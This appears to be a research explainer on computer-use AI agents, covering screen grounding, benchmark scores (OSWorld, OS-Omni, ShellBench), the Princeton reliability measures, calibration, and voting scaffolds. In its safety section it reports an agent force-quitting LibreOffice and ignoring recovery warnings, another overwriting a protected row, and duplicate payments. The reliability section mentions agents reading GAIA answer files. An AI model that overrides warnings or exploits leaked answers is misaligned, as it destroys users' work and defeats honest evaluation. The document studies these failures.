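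Small targets make grounding difficult. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) collected screenshots of professional software in which the average target covered 0.07% of the image. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, that is a square about 76 pixels wide. Some models at the time accepted only small images. One was limited to images 448 pixels wide, which would shrink the square to about 9 pixels.

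Shrinking the image also magnifies mistakes. If the scaffold shrinks a screenshot by a factor of s and the model misjudges a position by e pixels, the click lands s × e pixels away from the intended point on the real screen. A model that aims for the centre of a button w pixels wide hits it only if

s × e < w / 2.

In the example, s is about 8.6, so a 5-pixel error becomes 43 pixels. The button extends only 38 pixels from its centre, so the click misses.

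Every other stage can fail too. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) inspected failed runs by agents that worked from screenshots and found these typical mistakes.

| Stage | Typical mistake |
|---|---|
| Reading the screen | Misreads a label or the text of a document |
| Finding the target | Picks a neighbouring button or the wrong cell |
| Acting | Types into the wrong field |
| Waiting | Acts before the page has loaded, or ignores a permission prompt |
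| Checking | Stops when an edit is visible but not saved or sent |

The screen can also change while the model is thinking. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a travel site with a promotional pop-up that keeps moving. The agent correctly located the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. The agent was acting on an outdated screenshot, so better image understanding would not have helped.

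Agents sometimes fail to notice that the screen hasn't changed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

### Finding one small button

ScreenSpot-Pro, the test by Li and colleagues, measures grounding alone. People with at least five years' experience with programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD took screenshots during their normal work, wrote an instruction for each, and drew a box around the correct target. The test has 1,581 instructions from 23 applications and three operating systems. A model gets an instruction right if the point it chooses falls inside the expert's box.

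The best model scored 18.9% in early 2025. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest where the target might be, for example near a related button, and gave the same grounding model an enlarged crop of that area. The score rose to 48.1% without further training. This suggests that image size caused many of the errors, although GPT-4o's knowledge of how programs arrange their controls also contributed to the improvement. By October 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters that zooms in step by step had reached 52.8%, according to *GUI-Spotlight* (2025). These scores come from small models and are now mainly of historical interest.

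### Completing whole tasks

OSWorld, which XLANG Lab released in 2024, tests agents on whole tasks on a Linux computer, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. When the agent stops, a program checks the state of the computer. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, according to Epoch AI's 2025 review of the test. College students solved 72% of the original tasks, typically in about two minutes each.

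The best agents solved less than 10% of the tasks at first and almost 70% by the time of the review. XLANG Lab corrected many tasks in July 2025 and called the result OSWorld-Verified. On 7 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The model had no text description of the screen and no separate channel for running code. The best complete system reached 90.2%.

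OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expenses claim using receipts, bank records and an email that arrives partway through. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 44.3%, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

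Companies often report a higher number, the partial score, which gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task. An expenses claim with the wrong amount could pass most of the checkpoints and be useless to the person submitting it. Opus 5's partial score was 77.7%, and OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task. Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and a score of 41.7% for complete tasks, but Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, warns that Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading.

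OS-Omni, from November 2026, is a better test of whether agents can work by sight, because its rules for desktop tasks forbid using a terminal or writing scripts that bypass the screen. Each of its 300 tasks takes a person about 68 steps. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| System | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
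| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| iOS (iPhone) | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Computer and phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

People did about equally well on every operating system, while Gemini's score fell from 95.8% on Linux to 18.8% on iOS. Weak image understanding alone probably can't explain such a large difference, since the same model processed both screens. The agents may do better on Linux because developers have had years to prepare their models for OSWorld, a benchmark that runs on it. Phones also have controls that desktops lack, such as spinning wheels for choosing a date.

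Each system has only 48 tasks, and the combined row only 12, so small differences in the table mean little. The agents saw only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. They might have done better with a longer memory, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

### What an OSWorld score measures

A high OSWorld score does not always mean that an agent is good at using a screen. Epoch AI found that agents could do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, where they type commands and read text. In another 30%, they could replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and short Python programs. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a few lines of code can do without the agent looking at any cell.

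Agents do take these shortcuts. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that can both click and type commands. Commands made up a reported 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified, and it used at least one in 92.0% of the tasks.

Still, if Epoch AI's percentages hold for the current version, coding skill can't account for all of Fable 5's 86.0%. Even if Fable 5 solved every task in the 45% that need little or no clicking, the other 41 percentage points must come from the 55% that do need the screen. It must therefore have solved at least about three-quarters of those tasks.

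The score also depends on whether the agent correctly guesses what an instruction means. One task asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough. They could not say how many tasks were ambiguous, but reasoned that the share was at most 28%, because people had solved the other 72%.

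About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the checking program required a car rental to start and end at noon, which the instruction did not mention. About another 10% relied on live websites, which can change at any time. XLANG Lab changed most of the instructions in a July 2025 update and had changed about 10% again by the time of the review. Scores from 2024, 2025 and 2026 therefore do not measure progress on one fixed set of tasks.

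Dong and colleagues checked 57 runs that OSWorld-Verified had marked as failures. In eight of them, the agent had found an acceptable solution that the checking program rejected, and in two the task itself was broken, so about 18% of the verdicts were wrong. As agents improve, such faults will cause a larger share of their remaining failures. The difference between scores of 86% and 90% may therefore reflect faults in the test as much as differences between the agents.

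### Is the problem seeing or acting?

One way to measure these limits is to give a model the same task with screenshots and with text. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) did this with three websites, each rebuilt in six designs from different periods of the web's history. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed 24.3% of tasks when given the pages' underlying code and 0.6% when given screenshots. Gemma-3 12B completed 15.3% with code and 8.8% with screenshots. People completed about 97%.

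Redesigning the pages also hurt agents that worked from screenshots more than agents that worked from the page's code. When Ishmam and Marino drew numbered marks on the screenshots to help Qwen find its targets, its success rate ranged from about 3% to 21% depending on the design. When Qwen used the code instead, its success rate ranged only from 20% to 28%. Understanding screenshots is clearly a serious limit for small models like these, but Fable 5's score from screenshots shows that it restricts the strongest models far less.

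Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with larger models in *GUI vs. CLI*. They compared two kinds of agent on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same goals, starting points and checks for both. One kind could use only the screen. The other could use only a library of text commands that other developers had written for each program, and could not write its own code to change the files.

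| Model | Screen | Text commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The text commands did worse mainly because they were incomplete and could produce only 37.6% of the results that the checking programs tested for. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, GPT-5.5's success rate with text rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, so a text interface helps only if it covers the whole job. They used the checking programs to decide what to add, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect.

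Another way to separate seeing from acting is to sort failures by cause, as Dong and colleagues did for 122 genuine failures in five tests of computer use.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Planning, such as misreading the request or repeating a hopeless plan | 35.2% |
| Execution, such as clicking the wrong place | 13.9% |
| Checking, such as not noticing that an action had no effect | 39.3% |
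| Other or unclear | 11.5% |

Only nine of the 122 failures came from choosing the wrong place on the screen, but the categories don't separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning. An agent that keeps clicking a dead button may not see that the screen is unchanged, or may see it but not infer that the button doesn't work. The two AI models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately on the causes, scoring 0.41 where chance would give 0. People then settled the disagreements.

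Zhou and colleagues examined 80 of GPT-5.4's failed screen runs and attributed 39% of the failures to not finding the right menu or control, and the other 61% to mistakes in the procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation. XLANG Lab likewise concluded that agents fail on long tasks more because they lose track of requirements and don't check their work than because they control the screen poorly.

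Poor vision limits agents more when the task is visual. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that require precise shapes or layouts, GPT-5.5 earned a partial score of 51% and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 44%. In one task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a metal bracket in a design program. The bracket looked right, but its geometry was wrong. In a video task, they worked from still frames and lost the timing of the transitions. Newer models have higher overall scores, but in Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of elementary questions, most of the leading models' errors were still visual.

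Such difficulties can make tasks hard for an agent even when they are easy for people. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, while 44% were hard, judging by the agents' average partial scores. Closing a moving pop-up takes a person a second or two, so a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to whether an agent can close one.

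### Why a misread screen is dangerous

When an agent clicks the wrong button, that button usually works too, so the agent doesn't get the error message that a misspelled command would usually produce. It may then continue as if it had clicked the right one, and even a low rate of such mistakes adds up over the hundreds of actions in a long task.

In OS-Omni's simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. On its simulated travel site, another agent made five confirmed bookings, but it booked one trip twice and left out another. With real accounts, both mistakes would have cost somebody money.

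A slow page can cause an agent to pay twice. Suppose the agent presses Transfer and takes its next screenshot before the bank's page has changed. The form still looks the same, so the agent reasonably concludes that its click missed and presses the button again. To avoid the mistake, it would have to check the list of past transactions before trying again.

Programs use warnings and confirmation boxes to protect people from mistakes, but an agent may treat these as obstacles. XLANG Lab describes an agent that encountered an unexpected prompt in the office suite LibreOffice. It force-quit the software several times and ignored warnings about recovering documents. A web page can also contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead the agent, so an agent can make a harmful click even when it reads the screen correctly.

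### Which screen work to hand over

Agents are best suited to short jobs in ordinary Linux and web programs where the controls are large, the screen stays still until the user acts, and a person can check the result before it takes effect, such as filling in a form for someone else to submit or changing the layout of a copy of a document. They are poorly suited to unsupervised work on iPhones and Macs, exact engineering drawings, video editing, and anything that moves or expires between the agent's actions. A person should approve each payment, message or deletion, preferably by checking the amount or recipient in the program itself rather than in the agent's summary.

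Agents usually do better with a complete text or code interface, where one exists, than with the screen. They work faster and don't have to click small targets or rely on outdated screenshots. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent using commands averaged 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 using the screen. The agents using the screen completed more of the tasks, however. Commands help most when a task involves many items. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every agent using commands beat every agent using the screen on 45 phone tasks, such as filtering long lists. But the researchers had chosen tasks that favour commands, and the agents using the screen ran on small open models.

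Agents can also use a browser's accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, fields and labels on a page that browsers provide for screen readers. This lets an agent choose a field by name instead of estimating its position. But *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that many sites have incomplete outlines because their developers did not do the extra work, so some agents combine the outline with screenshots. When researchers added the outline to an agent's screenshots in *OSWorld-Human* (2025), the agent needed more steps in most applications.

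An agent that works in code can also miss things that the screen would have shown. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. It edited the file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible program and left the row intact, but it missed an approval that arrived in a chat message. An agent that edits files through code should therefore open the result in the program that people will use and compare it with the original.

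## Does a more capable model make a more reliable agent?

A more capable model usually makes an agent more reliable, but reliability has improved less than capability, and less evenly. Newer agents repeat their successes more often and break fewer rules, but they are only slightly better at telling which of their own results are wrong.

In the most detailed study of the question, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The final version of their paper, published at ICML 2026, adds newer models and corrects one of the main measures.

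### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants and cars have long measured reliability separately from average performance. Rabanser and colleagues found four concerns that recur in these fields and turned them into twelve measures of agent reliability. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
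| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of the agent's success survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats and field names change |
| | Wording | How much survives when the user rephrases the request |
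| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to each actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs,

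outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

The three robustness measures are ratios. For example,

fault robustness = success rate with faults / success rate without faults,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that normally completes 80% of tasks and completes 60% when its tools sometimes fail scores 0.75.

To calculate calibration, testers sort the results into groups by stated confidence. If group b holds n_b of the N results, then

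calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in b − average confidence in b|.

Discrimination compares every success with every failure:

discrimination = pairs in which the success got the higher confidence / all pairs.

An agent that assigns confidence at random scores about 0.5. The Brier score combines both properties. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

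The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still get a high average.

### How the Princeton team tested the models

The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files, and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the customer-service test, the agent handles airline bookings and refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

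Each agent attempted every task five times. For the wording test, GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the environment test, software changed details that should not matter, for example by writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. It also simulated faults, such as timeouts or server errors, in 20% of tool calls. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

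The final version of the paper covers 15 models, one more than the first versions, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the spring of 2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, still covered only these 15 in late November 2026. They include none of the models that lead the December rankings.

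The final version also closes some loopholes in GAIA. Agents had been able to read the correct answers in a file next to their input or find copies of the benchmark online.

The table below sorts the dashboard's 15 agents by accuracy (the share of tasks they complete) and shows the average scores for each group of five.

| Agents | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Safety |
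|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate | 77% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Middle five | 56% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Five least accurate | 33% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The most accurate agents complete more than twice as many tasks as the least accurate, but their reliability score is only 0.12 higher. About 70% of that difference comes from predictability, and some of the gap in predictability just reflects the gap in accuracy. An agent that reports 100% confidence every time gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability rises whenever it completes more tasks, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail.

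Robustness has little room to improve, partly because the fault test is mild. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 10% of faults persist through all three retries, so the agent sees an error in about 2% of its calls. Rewording the request lowers accuracy more than tool faults do. The agent with the highest reliability score loses about 16% of its accuracy when the wording changes but none when tools fail.

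### A consistency score that rewards steady failure

The first versions of the paper calculated outcome consistency differently. For each task, they divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. This does not work for results that are either 0 or 1, because their success rate already determines their variance. If K runs have a success rate of p, and at least one run succeeds and one fails,

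sample variance = K / (K − 1) × p(1 − p)

score = 1 − sample variance / (p(1 − p)) = −1 / (K − 1).

The success rate cancels out, so with five runs, every task with mixed results gets −0.25, whether three runs succeeded or four. The old formula replaced this score with 0. A task on which all runs agree gets 1, so the average over all tasks was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

Four readers reported the mistake, and Princeton University replaced the formula with (2p − 1)². The new formula distinguishes between four successes and three, but it still gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails, because p = 0 gives 1. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent scores higher for outcome consistency than GPT-5.5 (0.80 versus 0.71), although it completes 16.7% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completes 71.1%.

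This makes sense if consistency only means behaving the same way every time, but an agent can then lose points by improving. If it used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three runs out of five, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Smaller models may also score well because there are more tasks they always fail.

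The new score, like the old one, depends on accuracy. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0.04, and one with a 90% chance has 0.64. Running each task only five times also inflates the measured score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0. Pass^k is often more useful for choosing an agent because it gives no credit for failing every time.

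### Is higher accuracy enough?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can accurately report complete confidence. They accept this for a perfectly accurate agent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that agents with equal accuracy can still differ as much as Agents A and B do.

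The paper's data support the objection more than its headline suggests. The six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate, and the correlation between accuracy and reliability across all 15 agents is about 0.92. Some correlation is inevitable because the reliability score includes measures that depend on accuracy. Even so, ranking these agents by accuracy comes fairly close to ranking them by reliability.

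The scale also affects how small the improvements in reliability look. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% on its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. The failure rate fell by 48% and the gap to a perfect reliability score fell by 42%, so the two improved by nearly the same proportion, even though a gain of 0.08 looks small next to one of 19 percentage points.

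The GAIA results are better evidence for the Princeton team's conclusion. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency is easier on the airline tasks because the set of actions is limited, while an agent searching the open web can take a different route each time.

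The tests may also have understated the consistency of newer models. The team set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to zero wherever it could. Models that reason at length don't offer this setting, so many of the newer models ran with their defaults, while most of the older ones had the advantage of running at zero.

Two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and the team used only one scaffold for each. METR's time horizons, which come from a much broader set of software tasks, give a different impression, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Agents are therefore completing much longer tasks than before at an average success rate of 80%, not just adding occasional successes on long tasks.

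### Current models on everyday tasks

A newer benchmark, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), has 100 tasks built from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. In one task, the agent must use a folder of emails, chat logs and saved web pages, some of them out of date, to choose a restaurant that a group of friends can reach and afford. A typical task comes with 188 files. The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the work, also maintains one of the five scaffolds tested.

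An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the tasks against lists of requirements, about half of which concern safety. A run passes only if it meets every requirement. In the November version, which covered 12 models and 53,100 runs, 15.7% of runs failed a safety requirement. In the December version, which covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, 17.1% did. The increase probably comes from the added models, four of which fail a safety requirement in more than 23% of runs.

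The table shows December results for eight of the models, averaged over the scaffolds. The fourth column is the share of a model's successful runs for which the other two runs of the same task under the same conditions also succeeded.

| Model | Runs that pass | All three runs pass | Successes repeated twice | Runs failing on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% | 9.4% |
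| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% | 16.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% | 20.6% |

The more capable models are clearly more dependable here. When GPT-6 Astra gets a task right in one run, it usually gets it right in the other two as well, while GPT-6 Luna does so less than half the time. But even Astra is far from dependable. Although it passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three runs, it passed about 26% of tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

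Models with similar pass rates can differ in reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra passes fewer runs than GPT-6.1 Sol but passes all three runs slightly more often. Safety can differ much more. Gemini 4 Carbon passes almost as many runs as GPT-6.2 Astra but fails a safety requirement more than twice as often. Some of Gemini's failures may be runs that produced no result, since some runs failed every requirement. Without those runs, its safety failure rate is 15.8%, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

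An agent can also do the job correctly and still do something unsafe. Among runs that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% failed a safety requirement. In a task about freight bills, 40% of runs recommended a payment that was duplicated, had the wrong total, or included another month's charges. Some safety failures are omissions. In the 20 tasks chosen for public release, the safety requirement that agents failed most often was to arrange cover for a child's school pickup, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails it. An answer can fail about half of the ten most frequently failed safety requirements in those tasks by leaving something out, so these requirements partly measure whether the answer is complete.

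The grading is also stricter than many users would be. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Most of the rest failed only because they left out the names of the files that supported the choice, which the user had asked for.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the grading, as Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. When the AI judge graded the same 40 answers repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The agents are therefore probably somewhat more consistent than they appear in the table.

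The judge's mistakes also affect the safety figures, though they could roughly cancel out. Human reviewers disagreed with seven of the 17 safety failures they checked and three of the 84 passes. The judge's error rate in this sample was higher for failures, but agents meet about 94% of individual safety requirements, so even a small share of wrong passes means many missed failures.

### Knowing when to call a human

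An unreliable agent is much easier to use if it can flag the results that need checking. This depends more on discrimination than on calibration, but calibration has improved much more. On the Princeton dashboard, average calibration rises from 0.54 for the five least accurate agents to 0.86 for the five most accurate, while average discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

Capability and reliability don't always improve together. For example, suppose an older and a newer agent each attempt 100 jobs and succeed at 60.

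| Agent | Stated confidence | Jobs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 95% | 50 | 40 |
| Older | 85% | 50 | 20 |
| Newer | 60% | 100 | 60 |

The older agent's stated confidence is 15 points too high in the first group and 45 points too high in the second, which gives a calibration of 0.70. The newer agent's calibration is a perfect 1, because its stated confidence is 60% and it succeeds 60% of the time.

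But the newer agent's confidence is the same for every job, so it can't help identify which jobs failed. Testers usually count each tie as half, which gives the newer agent a discrimination of 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the older agent.

Suppose a person has time to check 50 of the 100 jobs. With the older agent, they would check the jobs it gave 85% confidence and find 30 of the 40 failures. With the newer agent, they would have to choose at random and would find about 20.

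Calibration matters for a different decision, which is whether to check the agent's work. If a company told its staff to check every job with a stated confidence below 80%, they would check none of the older agent's work and miss all 40 failures. The newer agent's stated confidence is 60%, so the company would at least know not to use any of its results unchecked.

An overconfident agent can become better calibrated just by lowering its confidence ratings. If the older agent subtracted 30 points from every rating, its calibration would rise from 0.70 to 0.85, but its discrimination would stay at 0.71 because the order of the ratings would not change. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that something similar has happened to real models. Developers seem to have trained away much of the models' overconfidence, so the models estimate their overall success rate better but have not become much better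 at recognising individual failures.

Three of the five most accurate agents on the dashboard would have got a higher Brier score by giving their average success rate as their confidence on every task. The agents could not have known that rate in advance, but a company that keeps records of an agent's work could. The most accurate agent completes 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than chance.

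Discrimination has improved somewhat on the airline tasks, but from a very low level. The Princeton team checked whether accuracy rises when an agent's least confident results are excluded. For most models on these tasks, accuracy rose no more than if results had been excluded at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did moderately better. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat useful, but discrimination was no better in recent models and was worse in some of the newest.

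These results come from asking the agent for a single number, which an ordinary user of a commercial model can do. A separate model that reviews the record of the run might do better, at extra cost. The agents gave their ratings after finishing the job. Such a rating can help a person decide which reports to check, but it comes too late to stop a payment the agent has already sent, and it does not show whether the agent would have recognised a difficult job beforehand.

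For now, a company should not rely on an agent to recognize when it needs help. A fixed rule, such as requiring a supervisor to approve every refund above $500, works even when the agent is confident and wrong, as long as the scaffold enforces it.

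## How much can tools, checks and retries make up for a weak model?

Developers can build several fixes into a scaffold without changing the model, such as sending every large refund to a supervisor. These fixes can make an unreliable model dependable on tasks where software can check whether the result is correct, but they help much less on other tasks.

| Repair | Weakness it addresses | What it needs |
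|---|---|---|
| External tools | Slips in exact work, missing facts | A model that picks the right tool and reads the result properly |
| Small steps | Errors that build up over a long job | A known way to divide the job |
| Repeated attempts | Bad luck in a single run | A way to pick out the good attempt, and failures that do no damage |
| Voting | Bad luck, when no check exists | Answers that software can compare, and runs that fail on different tasks |
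| Checking | Mistakes the model doesn't notice | A check that rarely accepts wrong results |
| Memory | Information lost during a long job | Notes that contain what later steps need |
| Teams of agents | Jobs too large or slow for one agent | An agent responsible for the combined result |

Tools are much better at removing errors of execution than errors of judgement. A program that totals invoices won't make arithmetic mistakes, but it will add up the wrong column if the model picks that column.

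### Voting among several runs

In voting, the scaffold runs the same task several times and keeps the most common answer. Suppose three independent runs are each right with probability p, and all wrong runs give the same wrong answer. The majority is right if all three runs are right or exactly two are, so

chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts raises 80% accuracy to about 90%, but it lowers 40% to about 35%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. With more attempts, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another.

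Agent B, which solves each task 60% of the time, would improve only to 65% with three runs and to about 85% with 25. Agent A would not improve, because it always fails the same four tasks.

A scaffold can also require more than a majority vote. If it accepts an answer only when all three runs agree, an agent with 80% accuracy is right on 98% of the tasks it answers but leaves 48% of all tasks unanswered. That could be worthwhile for approving payments but not for suggesting restaurants. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a method for choosing the threshold when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse.

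### When the runs share a mistake

These figures apply when runs fail independently. Suppose that every run fails on one task in ten because the instruction is ambiguous, and that each run independently succeeds 89% of the time on the rest. The agent's average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority vote among three runs is right only 87% of the time, and more runs cannot raise that above 90%. If every failure had a shared cause like this, voting would leave accuracy at 80%.

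A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a set of runs is worth. With N runs and an average correlation of ρ between their errors,

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between runs is 0.3, eight runs count as only 2.6 independent votes, and a thousand count as no more than 3.3. Telling each run to use a different strategy did not solve this problem in the mathematics competition the paper describes.

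Voting across repeated runs can even lower a model's score. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4%, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5%. When the model misread a scene, it tended to misread it the same way in at least two of the runs.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On difficult science questions where at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

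Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much combining their answers helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the best models' votes are among the least independent.

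A method that chooses among several models' answers can't be right when all of the answers are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, which limits any such method to about 95% accuracy on those 330 problems. Choosing the right answer was the harder part. On a mixture of easier questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, while choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 96.7%. The best of four programs for predicting which model to use on each question closed only about 9% of that gap, and this improvement could have been due to chance.

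### A million steps without an error

Voting works best on small steps that the model nearly always gets right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. By the pⁿ formula, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing.

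The MAKER system prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt includes the strategy, the current position of the disks, and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold keeps collecting replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, the system made every move correctly.

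If each reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree, an answer that must lead by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

If a model is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives it a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives it a 99% chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

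The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. The position of the disks provides all the information needed for the next call. Each position has one correct move under that strategy, and software can compare two moves exactly. The moves were also about equally easy, and errors rarely coincided. In two runs of 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice.

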